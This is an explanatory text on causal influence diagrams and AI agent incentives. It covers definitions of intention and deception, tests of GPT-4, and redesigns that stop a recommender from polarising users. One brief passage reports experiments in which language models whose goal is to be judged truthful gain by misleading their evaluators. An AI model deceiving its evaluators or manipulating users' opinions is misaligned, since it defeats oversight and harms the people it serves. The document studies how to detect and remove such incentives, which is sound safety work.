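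Ward and colleagues argue that the 2018 definition goes wrong when luck can produce the best outcome. They imagine a recommender that maximises viewing time and can show people either what they like or something addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which produces more viewing time than any choice of content could. By the 2018 definition, the recommender intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, although it can't cause them to fall asleep.

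Ward and colleagues' own definition applies the guarantee in particular settings of the exogenous variables. It uses a smallest set of settings as well as a smallest set of variables, which excludes settings in which the outcome would have happened anyway. Under this definition, the program intends people to watch when its choice of content causes them to, but not when they are asleep. The researchers prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

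Intention also differs from an instrumental control incentive because it depends on the agent's own model. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. A definition of intention therefore needs a diagram of the agent's beliefs. An instrumental control incentive depends on the actual environment and what every optimal policy would do there, whether or not any particular agent has worked it out.

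### Does the recommender intend to polarise people?

These definitions give different answers with the recommender's original figures, assuming the program's model of its users matches the diagram. The program shows everyone inflammatory posts, and the natural alternative is to show everyone neutral ones.

To apply the 2018 definition to the later opinion, suppose 72% of users were certain to end up polarised, exactly as they do now, and the program switched to neutral posts. It would get

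0.72 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.284

clicks per post, far below the current 0.676. Guaranteeing the polarisation doesn't make neutral posts as good, so by this definition the program does not intend to influence opinions. The other policies don't reach 0.676 either. Choosing particular settings, as Ward and colleagues do, doesn't help, because no user in the model clicks on a neutral post when polarised that they would have ignored when calm. The only intended result is the clicks themselves. If those were guaranteed, any post would do.

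That verdict is strange, because inflammatory posts would do worse than neutral ones if they left opinions unchanged. It arises because polarised users are valuable to the recommender only if it shows them inflammatory posts, and here the same post both polarises users and does better because they are polarised. Ward and colleagues say that their definition covers an agent's means as well as its ends. It does in their example of a robot that fetches coffee, since the robot can skip grinding the beans, say, if someone has already ground them, but the recommender can't skip the inflammatory post just because the user is already polarised.

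Carey gives a second definition that handles this case. He calls the earlier idea "additive" intent, because it gives the alternative policy the benefit of the agent's effect on X. His "subtractive" version takes that benefit away from the policy the agent chose:

E_π[U_{X_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U].

The agent intends to influence X if, without its effect on X, the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative. X must again belong to a smallest set with this property. Without their effect on opinions, the recommender's inflammatory posts would score 0.34, while neutral posts score 0.41, so the program intends to influence opinions when it chooses the inflammatory ones.

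Subtractive intent is the closer of the two to the instrumental control incentive. Both definitions replace X with the value it would have had after a different choice. Any change in expected utility is enough for the incentive, but subtractive intent requires a loss large enough to remove the advantage over the alternative policy. If the program could get 0.676 clicks by changing people's opinions and 0.5 without changing them, it would still beat the 0.41 from neutral posts without the change, so it would have an instrumental control incentive on opinions but no subtractive intent to influence them.

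All these concepts nevertheless have the same graphical test, a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Carey and Ward et al. each prove this for their own definitions. If either half of the path is missing, fixing X at its value under a different policy has no effect on utility, so X can't belong to a smallest set that makes a difference. If the whole path is there, a model in which every node on it after the decision copies the one before satisfies all the definitions. In that model, an agent that chooses 1 would do just as well by choosing 0 if X were certain to be 1, and would get a utility of 0 if X were 0.

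The definitions disagree only about which models with such a path have the property. They disagree, for example, about the recommender with its original figures. A designer who needs to rule out manipulation by looking at the arrows can therefore ignore the disagreement, but someone who wants to show that a particular system is manipulating people has to choose a definition and defend it.

### Testing trained systems for intentions

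A trained system's beliefs are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues also offer a definition based on behaviour, which needs no utility function. The system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the system remains optimal under every change to its environment and departs from its usual policy only for a strictly higher utility.

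Ward and colleagues first apply the definition of intention to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on that version kept running to the end even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Its behaviour did not change when the coin was guaranteed, so by this definition it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so it had intended to get one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every smallest set of outcomes, which the full definition requires.

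They then tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

In one test, the user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

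In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. They also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", which suggests it treated that word as a means to an end.

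In a final test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the extra sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the first translation could still have been intentional.

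The same problem affects the more convincing tests. Adding a sentence to the prompt that guarantees an outcome can also give the model new information or change which goal it pursues. For example, the news about the ambulance changes what advice a patient needs. Ward and colleagues also print only one conversation for each version of a prompt and don't report how often GPT-4 replied in the same way. The tests illustrate how one could look for intentions in a language model, but they are weak evidence about GPT-4's intentions.

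### Side effects and impact incentives

An agent can do damage through effects that have nothing to do with its goal. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would:

Fire → Insurance money → Bob's utility

Fire → Alice's car

No path runs from the car to Bob's utility, so he can have no instrumental control incentive on the car, and he did not intend to destroy it. He would have had just as much reason to start the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

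Carey defines impact incentives to cover such cases. They are present when optimal behaviour affects a variable, either as a means to utility or as a side effect. To make this precise, he chooses a baseline policy π′ for comparison, a measure δ of the distance between two values of X, and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c,

where X_π and X_π′ are the values of X under the two policies. For Bob, the baseline could be to leave the garage alone, and the distance could be 1 if the two policies leave the car in different states and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy is to start the fire, which destroys a car that would have survived, so the average distance is 1. There is an impact incentive for any threshold below that.

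The graph admits an impact incentive on X if directed paths run from the decision to X and from the decision to a utility node. The two paths can be separate, as they are for Bob. If the decision can't affect X, X has the same value under every policy. If the decision can't affect utility, all policies are optimal, including the baseline, so at least one optimal policy has no impact. When both paths exist, the usual copying model proves that an impact incentive is possible. In this model, the agent's choice of 0 or 1 passes unchanged to X and to the utility, the optimal policy always chooses 1, and the baseline always chooses 0.

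Choosing the baseline is harder than applying the test. The recommender's optimal policy changes the later opinion of 42% of users compared with always showing neutral posts, and all of those users would otherwise have stayed calm. But the same policy has no impact if the baseline is a previous version that already showed everyone inflammatory posts. A company that measures each release against the one before could therefore report very little impact while its users remained as polarised as before.

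An effect can be a side effect even when the graph allows it to be a means. Suppose all users clicked on 90% of inflammatory posts and 30% of neutral ones, whatever their opinions. The program would still polarise the same 42% of users, but the change in their opinions would gain it no clicks. The diagram could still include the arrow from opinion to clicks, so the test would not rule out an instrumental control incentive, even though the program would have none at these click rates.

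Which of the two incentives a system has can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, about Q-learning. This is a training method in which a program learns to estimate the reward that each action will lead to and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the program as an agent that maximises the actual reward, its action affects the next state of the environment, and that state affects the reward:

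Action → Next state → Reward

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But we could also draw only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest estimate. Its utility is then the estimate, which it computes from the current state and the action:

Action → Estimated reward

Action → Next state → Reward

In the second diagram, the actual reward is a chance node. The next state no longer lies on a path to utility, so the graph allows only an impact incentive on it. The program is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the environment may be just as finely adjusted to the reward in both. Calling a harmful effect "only" a side effect shouldn't reassure a designer if training shaped the estimates to account for that effect. Carey hopes that more basic modelling assumptions will eventually settle which variables to treat as decisions, but considers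 the question open.

### The five incentives compared

The tests for influence overlap more than those for information. In a diagram with one decision, any chance node that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the tests for value of control and for an impact incentive. Value of control also covers variables that the agent can't affect, and impact incentives also cover variables that don't matter to its utility. The last column of the table lists the chance nodes in the recommender for which the graph admits each incentive.

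| Incentive | Question about a variable X | Graphical test | Chance nodes in the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it knew X before deciding? | X is not a descendant of the decision, and the graph does not d-separate X from the utility nodes that the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations | Initial opinion, estimate |
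| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy change its decision under some change to X? | A directed path runs from X to the decision in the minimal reduction | Initial opinion, estimate |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could also set X? | A directed path runs from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction | Initial opinion, estimate, later opinion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, does the decision's effect on X change the agent's utility? | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node | Later opinion |
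| Impact incentive | Does every optimal policy make X differ from what it would be under a baseline policy? | Directed paths run from the decision to X and from the decision to a utility node | Later opinion |

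## Diagrams with several decisions or several agents

The tests in the last two sections are for diagrams with one decision. A recommender usually shows each user many posts, and what it gains from one can depend on what it shows later.

Carey illustrates the difficulty with a combination lock. An agent sets two digits, each from 0 to 9, and scores 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. The combination is 9, 9:

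First choice → First digit → Score

Second choice → Second digit → Score

Combination → Score

If the agent sets the first digit to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because only another 9 will open the lock. If it sets the first digit to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does next, so the incentive disappears. Likewise, an agent that is going to get the second digit wrong has no such incentive on the first.

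Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive. To check for an incentive at one decision, he inserts rules for all the other decisions, which leaves an ordinary single-decision model. The incentive may be present in that model:

- under every policy the agent could follow,
- under every optimal policy,
- under at least one optimal policy, or
- under at least one policy, optimal or not.

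Each version implies the ones below it. The incentive on the lock's second digit is present under every optimal policy, but not under every policy. If the lock also opened whenever the first digit was 7, the incentive would be absent under optimal policies that start with 7 but present under those that start with 9. If opening the lock with a 7 scored 2 points, every optimal policy would start with 7, and only an agent following a suboptimal policy would have the incentive.

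### A recommender with two posts

Suppose the recommender shows two posts to a user who starts out calm. It sees the user's opinion after the first post before it chooses the second. The figures are the invented ones from earlier sections, except that an inflammatory post now polarises 40% of calm users instead of 60%. O1 and O2 are the user's opinions after each post, and U1 and U2 are the clicks:

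D1 → O1 ⇢ D2 → O2 → U2

D1 → U1

O1 → U1

O1 → O2

D2 → U2

A calm user clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.5 and on an inflammatory one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A program scored on a single post would therefore show the neutral one. With two posts, the best way to start depends on the rule for the second. The table gives the expected total clicks:

| First post | Second post always neutral | Second post always inflammatory | Second post matches the user's opinion |
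|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Inflammatory | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

If the program is going to match the second post to the user's opinion, it should start with an inflammatory post. This loses 0.08 clicks at first, but 40% of users become polarised and click on the second post with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, which gains 0.16. If the second post is going to be neutral, polarising people only loses clicks.

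### Holding the other decisions fixed

The simplest way to deal with several decisions is to analyse one at a time and treat the others as part of the environment, by turning their nodes into chance nodes. We can then apply the single-decision tests. Carey proves that if the resulting diagram fails the test for a response incentive, an instrumental control incentive or an impact incentive, then the decision doesn't have that incentive in any of the four senses. This holds whatever the agent does at its other decisions, because a chance node can have any function, including one that a policy would supply.

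If the diagram passes the test, finding out whether the incentive exists requires numbers, and therefore particular rules for the other decisions. The answer applies only to those rules. Suppose a designer assumes that the second post will always be neutral. The best first post is also neutral, and the program benefits from keeping the user calm. But if training also adjusts the second rule, the program will end up matching its posts to people's opinions and will benefit from polarising them. Both versions have an instrumental control incentive on O1, but in opposite directions.

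Treating the other rules as fixed is reasonable if they are in fact fixed, for instance because a separate program picks the second post and nobody is retraining that program. It can mislead if the same training process shapes both decisions.

### Soluble diagrams

In the two-post recommender, we don't have to guess the later rule. The program sees the user's opinion before it chooses the second post, and how the user came to hold that opinion doesn't affect what happens next. We can therefore work out the best second rule, which is to match the post to the opinion, without knowing the first rule. Given that second rule, the best first post is the inflammatory one.

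A diagram is soluble if the agent's decisions can be optimised one at a time in this way. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, take their definition from Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen, who published it in 2000. It gives the following test:

1. Give each decision an extra parent, which stands for the rule that the agent follows there.
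2. Put the decisions in an order. The order in which the agent makes them is a good first try.
3. For each decision, find the utility nodes it can affect. Check that the decision and its observations d-separate these utility nodes from the rules for all earlier decisions.
4. If every decision passes, the diagram is soluble. If one fails, try another order. If no order works, the diagram is insoluble.

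In the recommender, the rule for the first post can affect U2 only through O1. The program observes O1 before the second decision, which blocks the path, so the diagram is soluble.

Now suppose that the program has no memory and can't see O1. The path from the first rule to U2 is open, so the order D1, D2 fails. The reverse order fails as well, because the rule for the second post affects U2, which is also downstream of the first decision. The diagram is insoluble, and optimising one decision at a time can go wrong. The program now has four policies that don't randomise:

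| | Second post neutral | Second post inflammatory |
|---|---|---|
| First post neutral | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| First post inflammatory | 0.80 | 1.03 |

A program that shows two neutral posts gets 1.00 clicks. Making only the first post inflammatory lowers this to 0.80, and making only the second inflammatory lowers it to 0.92. A designer who checked each decision separately would conclude that the program has no incentive to polarise anyone, although it would get the most clicks by showing two inflammatory posts.

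A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers all of its earlier decisions and observations, an older assumption called "no forgetting" or perfect recall. But a diagram can be soluble with less memory. For the recommender, either seeing the user's current opinion or remembering which post it showed is enough. Game theorists call solubility "sufficient recall".

### Which observations are worth having

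In a soluble diagram, the graphical test for value of information is close to the one for a single decision, but we form the minimal reduction differently. We delete one information link that isn't requisite, test the remaining links again, and repeat until all of them are requisite. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that the result doesn't depend on the order of deletion.

We need to repeat the test because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose an agent sees a coin land, writes itself a note, and later has to say which side came up:

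Coin ⇢ Writing → Note ⇢ Answer → Score

Coin ⇢ Answer

Coin → Score

The agent can still see the coin when it answers, so the note adds no information, and we delete the link from Note to Answer. The writing decision then has no path to the score, so seeing the coin before writing is useless too, although we classed it as requisite in the first round of tests.

Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that this test is sound, and van Merwijk and colleagues later proved that it is complete for chance nodes. We can also test a variable that the agent doesn't observe if the diagram is still soluble with the extra link.

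In the two-post recommender, the link from O1 to the second post remains. The program gets 1.08 clicks with the link, but without it the best policy is to show two inflammatory posts, which gets 1.032 clicks. Seeing the user's opinion therefore adds 0.048 clicks.

The proof is harder than for one decision because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. In the proof for a single decision, the agent is rewarded for matching a random bit. If the agent also sees that bit at a second decision, it can match it then, and it no longer needs any information at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by making the agent's task at the second decision depend on the first decision.

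Their construction amounts to the following game. A coin shows 0 or 1, and the agent sees it at both decisions. Two closed drawers, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a random bit. At the first decision, the agent chooses which drawer to open. At the second, it names a drawer and says which bit is in it. The agent gets one point if the bit is correct and one point if the drawer's number matches the coin.

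An agent that sees the coin both times opens the matching drawer, reads the bit and scores 2. If it can't see the coin at the first decision, it opens the wrong drawer half the time. It then does best by naming the other drawer and guessing the bit, which scores 1.5 on average. Its overall average is 1.75, so seeing the coin at the first decision is worth 0.25 points. For diagrams with more decisions, the proof builds a tree of such tasks, in which each decision has to pass information to the next.

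The theorem does not cover memories of the agent's own past decisions. Suppose an agent picks two numbers and gets a point if they match. The first number passes the test for being requisite to the second decision, but remembering it has no value because the agent can plan from the start to pick 1 both times.

The paper applies the criterion to an AI system that receives suggested actions from a person over several steps. Because the person's policy is fixed, the diagram treats the suggestions as chance nodes. The criterion keeps every link from the suggestions, so the system may do better by using them to learn about its reward. The same is true of multi-round CIRL, in which a person and an agent share a reward (see the section on drawing diagrams). PyCID can apply the criterion automatically.

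### Agents that leave themselves messages

The coin example changes if the agent can no longer see the coin when it answers. It sees the coin, writes 0 or 1, forgets the coin, reads what it wrote, and then scores a point for naming the right side. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, analyse a diagram with this structure:

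Coin ⇢ Note ⇢ Answer → Score

Coin → Score

The note is now a decision, which the agent uses to signal to its later self. The agent can always score 1 with the note, but at most 0.5 without it. The diagram is insoluble because the right way to read the note depends on how the agent writes it. Writing 1 for heads works if the agent reads 1 as heads, and the opposite code works as well. The agent can get stuck at 0.5, because it has no reason to read its notes if it writes them at random, and no reason to write them carefully if it never reads them.

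An observation that isn't requisite is immaterial even when the diagram is insoluble. In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a stronger test that can identify more immaterial observations, including some past decisions. Nobody has shown whether the test identifies every immaterial observation.

Carey and colleagues prove part of what is needed. They show that every observation in a diagram is material in at least one model if three conditions hold throughout the diagram:

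- Every decision has a directed path to the utility.
- Every observation is requisite for the decision that receives it.
- For every observation, the rule for the decision that receives it stays d-connected to the utility, given the other decisions and observations and anything they determine. If the observation is itself a past decision, this leaves out what the agent saw when making it, unless another decision also observes it.

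The third condition distinguishes the note from the game of matching numbers. In the game, the agent's first number has no inputs, so under any rule that doesn't randomise, the agent knows its value in advance and has nothing to remember. The note depends on the coin, which the agent can't see later, so the note can give the agent new information.

The conditions have to hold for every observation, not just the one of interest. As in the game with the drawers, an early observation may be valuable only because later decisions pass its effects along, and the agent needs a reason to pass them along at each of those decisions.

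The unsolved cases are diagrams in which the third condition fails but Lee and Bareinboim's test still can't show that an observation is useless. The usual proof builds a model in which the agent needs the observation, but sometimes the agent can get the same information another way. Carey and colleagues prevent this in one model by adding noise to a competing source of information. The agent can then score 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. But when they add two more decisions to the diagram, the agent can score the maximum of 11 with or without the observation. It scrambles one of these decisions using the information it needs to pass on, then unscrambles it at the next. The final decision recovers the information by comparing the two. The observation might still be material in another model with the same diagram, or there might be no such model.

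This gap matters for judging whether a system could manipulate something over a series of decisions. Intentional manipulation still requires a directed path through the manipulated variable to the utility. Carey and colleagues point out that if this path passes through later decisions, the observation leading into each one must be material. Proving that one of these observations is immaterial therefore rules out manipulation along that path. In an insoluble diagram, the existing tests may fail to show that an observation is immaterial even when it is.

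### Several agents in one diagram

Another person or program may be making decisions and pursuing its own goal. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to this case. In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision or utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent maximises the expected sum of its own utilities.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use a job market as their main example. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree but not whether they work hard, and decides whether to offer them a job:

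Temperament ⇢ University ⇢ Job offer

Temperament, University, Job offer → Worker's utility

Temperament, Job offer → Firm's utility

The worker gets 5 for a job offer. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy one's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker and loses 2 for hiring a lazy one. It also loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker. These payoffs make it worth hiring anyone whose chance of being hard-working is at least one in three.

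The worker's best policy depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's best policy depends on who goes to university. Neither side has a policy that is best whatever the other does. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. This game has three kinds:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average utility |
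|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree; it may treat graduates in any way | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones | All graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates; it would hire others at most 60% of the time | 3.5 |

In the second of these, two thirds of the workers without a degree are lazy, so the firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. A hard worker is also indifferent, getting 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by staying at home. A lazy worker would get only 3 by going to university.

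The firm's average payoff is 0.5 in all three kinds of equilibrium, the same as if it hired everyone without looking at their education. But workers do much worse if everyone feels obliged to get a degree.

The payoffs and the diagram therefore don't determine what will happen. The answer to "How well off are graduates?" is 4 in one kind of equilibrium and 3.5 in another, and the remaining kind has no graduates. Hammond and colleagues define the answer to such a question as the set of answers from all the equilibria that fit the evidence. An analyst who wants a single number has to justify choosing one equilibrium.

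### Mechanism nodes and structural causal games

An ordinary diagram has no arrows to show that one agent's policy depends on another's. Hammond and colleagues add them by giving each variable an extra parent, called a mechanism node. This node stands for the agent's decision rule if the variable is a decision, and otherwise for the probabilities that govern the variable. The test for solubility already used such nodes for decision rules.

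Arrows between mechanism nodes show what each agent takes into account when it chooses its rule. The firm's rule depends on the worker's, and the worker's on the firm's, which forms a cycle:

Worker's rule → Firm's rule → Worker's rule

Mechanism nodes can form a cycle, although the original variables still can't. Some arrows are unnecessary. For instance, once the worker knows whom the firm hires, what the firm values makes no further difference to the worker's best rule. Hammond and colleagues give a d-separation test that finds all the unnecessary arrows when agents choose best responses.

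The model also needs an assumption about how agents choose their rules. Assuming that everyone chooses a best response leads to Nash equilibria, but the model can also represent agents whose choices are slightly worse than optimal. Many combinations of rules may be consistent with the assumption, or none. If every agent has sufficient recall, at least one Nash equilibrium exists in which agents may randomise separately at each decision.

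If all the arrows between ordinary variables are causal, the model is a causal game. A structural causal game goes further and uses deterministic functions and exogenous variables, as a SCIM does for one agent. It can answer Pearl's three kinds of question, and the answers differ even within one equilibrium. Take the one in which half of the hard workers go to university:

- Workers who went to university get 4 on average, because all of them are hard-working.
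- If someone sent a worker chosen at random to university without the firm knowing, that worker would get 3.5 on average.
- Workers who stayed at home would have got about 3.3 on average if they had gone, because two thirds of them are lazy.

It also matters whether the agents know about an intervention before they choose their rules. In the game, the firm keeps its existing rule if a change is unannounced, which makes the change an intervention on an ordinary variable. The firm can adapt its rule to an announced change, which is an intervention on a mechanism node. Suppose a public lottery sends half of all workers to university. The firm then can't infer anything about temperament from a degree, so it hires everyone, and workers get 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 on average.

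An unannounced change doesn't always have a single definite effect. In the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, a worker secretly sent there could have an average payoff anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. The firm never expects to see a graduate, so nothing determines how it would treat one.

Counterfactuals need further assumptions when agents randomise. The firm's rule may be to hire 80% of people without a degree, but this doesn't determine whether it would have hired a particular rejected person under a slightly different rule. By default, Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent randomises independently for each rule and each situation it could face.

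*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) starts with an ordinary structural causal model and builds a game from it in which the agents' moves are interventions on the model's variables.

### Defining deception

An earlier paper by Ward and colleagues, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), uses structural causal games to define deception. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other to believe the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Belief is defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

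In the job market equilibrium where everyone goes to university, the firm hires a lazy graduate, just as it would if it had seen that they were hard-working. It would have rejected them if it had seen that they were lazy. By this definition, the firm falsely believes that the graduate is hard-working. The graduate went to university to get the offer and would have stayed at home if the offer had been certain, so they intentionally caused the firm to hire them. If we assume that people know their own temperament, the lazy graduate deceives the firm.

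In the other two kinds of equilibrium, lazy workers stay at home, as they would even if a job were guaranteed. A firm that acts as if they were hard-working may still hire them, but they didn't stay at home in order to get hired. So whether deception occurs can depend on the equilibrium as well as the payoffs.

The example also shows two problems with judging beliefs by behaviour. The firm knows that half of graduates are lazy but hires graduates anyway because the odds are good enough, so many people would say it hasn't been fooled. And when everyone goes to university, lazy and hard-working people behave identically, so their behaviour can't confirm what they believe about themselves.

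Ward and colleagues also ran experiments with language models that had the goal of being evaluated as truthful. A model with this goal can gain by misleading its evaluator if the evaluator has mistaken beliefs.

### Decisions that repeat over time

A diagram that shows every post in a long feed would be huge. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, propose building such models from smaller parts. Each part resembles a SCIM, but it can also restrict which options are available, as a budget restricts spending, and leave the values or probabilities of some inputs unspecified.

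Two parts fit together if variables in one supply the open inputs of the other. These shared variables are called the bridge. In the two-post recommender, the first part contains the first post and its clicks, the second contains the second post and its clicks, and O1 is the bridge.

Benthall and Lujan show that we can solve the second part first if its decisions and their observations d-separate the bridge from its utilities. The recommender meets this condition if it sees O1, but not if O1 is hidden. When the condition holds, we find the best second rule and its expected utility for each value of the bridge, then use these utilities to choose the first rule. If each part has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has 10 values, we check about 11,000 policies instead of a million combinations.

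The bridge has to contain everything from the first part that matters later. In one example, a person divides their spending between two periods, and the bridge is the amount saved. If heavy spending in the first period makes the person harder to satisfy in the second, the bridge must include past spending as well.

To make a model repeat, they specify which variables at the end of one period become the inputs to the next, and how much the next period counts. The result is a structural causal decision process. For the recommender, the user's opinion after one post becomes their opinion before the next. Suppose the feed never ends and each click counts β times as much as a click one post earlier. Showing a calm user one inflammatory post costs 0.08 clicks now. With probability 0.4, it gains 0.4 clicks on every later post, which is worth

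0.4 × 0.4 × β / (1 − β).

This exceeds 0.08 if β is greater than one third. The program in this example therefore has an incentive to polarise calm users unless it puts very little weight on future clicks.

In a structural causal decision process, β can itself be a variable. Economists use this to model people whose patience changes over time.

These processes also make memory explicit. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model for an agent that can't see the whole state of its environment. Researchers usually solve a POMDP by assuming the agent keeps track of everything its past observations imply. In a structural causal decision process, the agent gets only the information that the diagram's links provide, so it forgets by default and any memory needs its own variables.

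Memory can then be a decision with a cost. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a person with an uncertain income decides how much to spend, what to record about their finances, and how accurately to preserve the record, with greater accuracy costing more. Benthall and Lujan claim that a POMDP can't represent this problem, and conclude that their processes are strictly more expressive. The claim depends on the usual assumption that an agent in a POMDP updates its beliefs perfectly and at no cost.

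The drawback of this extra freedom is that the diagram for an agent with limited memory can easily be insoluble. Benthall and Lujan don't promise that every model built this way can be solved efficiently. Their paper contains worked examples but no experiments, and it covers only one agent. They leave games between several agents for future work.

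## Changing a design to remove an unwanted incentive

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. Designers who break every such path remove the incentive. For a diagram with one decision, the procedure is:

1. Choose the variable to protect, and find every path from the decision through it to a utility node.
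2. Choose an arrow to cut on each path. It must be one that the designers can remove from the real system as well as from the drawing.
3. Redraw the diagram, including any arrows that the new design adds.
4. Repeat the tests for all the incentives, and redo the calculations if there are numbers.

The last step matters because cutting a link can create an incentive elsewhere. Hiding applicants' schools from the university's grade predictor removed the response incentive on race but gave race value of information.

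In the recommender with a single post, the only path through the later opinion is D → O → U. To cut D → O, the company would need posts that can't change anyone's mind. It is easier to cut O → U, because the company chooses what to reward. *Agent Incentives* proposes learning a model of each person's preferences, freezing it, and using it to calculate the reward. The program then scores the clicks that the model predicts from the user's initial opinion, whatever the user actually does:

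I → M ⇢ D → U

I → U

I → O

D → O

This diagram was wrong for a program trained on real clicks, as the section on drawing diagrams explained, but it is right for this one. To calculate the new scores, we use the same invented click rates as before and apply them to the initial opinion instead of the later one:

| Predicted clicks | Neutral post | Inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate is calm | 0.471 | 0.177 |
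| Estimate is polarised | 0.311 | 0.605 |

The best policy now follows the estimate and scores 0.62 × 0.471 + 0.38 × 0.605 ≈ 0.522. Without the estimate, the program's best policy would be to show everyone neutral posts, which scores 0.41.

| | Reward for real clicks | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Inflammatory posts for everyone | Match the post to the estimate |
| Score on its own objective | 0.676 | 0.522 |
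| Real clicks | 0.676 | 0.589 |
| Users who end up polarised | 72% | 38.4% |
| Value of seeing the estimate | 0 | 0.112 |

The later opinion no longer has a path to utility, so the program can't have an instrumental control incentive on it, whatever the numbers. The program still affects opinions, though. If nobody saw an inflammatory post, 30% of users would end up polarised. Another 8.4% are calm users whom the service mistakes for polarised ones and then polarises by showing them the post (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6). Changing their minds doesn't affect the program's utility. The redrawn graph still admits an impact incentive on the later opinion.

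The redesign was meant to stop the program from changing users' politics, but it also gives the program a stronger incentive to learn what their politics are. The original program didn't use the estimate. The new one gains 0.112 from it and would gain another 0.098 from knowing each user's opinion exactly. The graphical test doesn't show this change, because both diagrams admit value of information for the estimate and the initial opinion. In this example, better information would at least help users, because a program that never mistook a calm user for a polarised one wouldn't polarise anyone.

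If the feed has more than one post, it matters when the company freezes the opinion. Suppose it refreshes the "initial" opinion before each post and trains the program on the total score for the whole feed. The first post then affects the opinion used to score the second, which restores the path through the user's opinion.

### Path-specific objectives

The redesigned recommender has a path-specific objective, which counts the decision's effects along some causal paths and ignores those along others. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed this approach for parts of the environment that they call "delicate". A variable is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to specify which ones its users should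 have. A share price is another, because an agent that deliberately moves it may be manipulating the market illegally.

Let Z be the delicate variable, a an action that the agent is considering and ā a default action. Apart from a constant, the objective is

U_{a, Z_ā},

the utility of taking action a if Z had the value it would have had after ā. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual as in the definition of an instrumental control incentive, but here the agent maximises it. If the agent will act again later, the designers also have to assume a policy for its later actions.

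Suppose the recommender's default is a neutral post. Neutral posts never change opinions, so Z_ā is the user's initial opinion and the objective is the redesigned one above. But suppose instead that the company's previous recommender showed everyone inflammatory posts, and the company makes that the default. The program now scores each post as if 72% of users were going to be polarised anyway. Showing everyone inflammatory posts scores 0.676, compared with 0.284 for neutral posts, so the program keeps showing everyone inflammatory posts. Just as many users end up polarised, even though the program has no incentive to influence their opinions.

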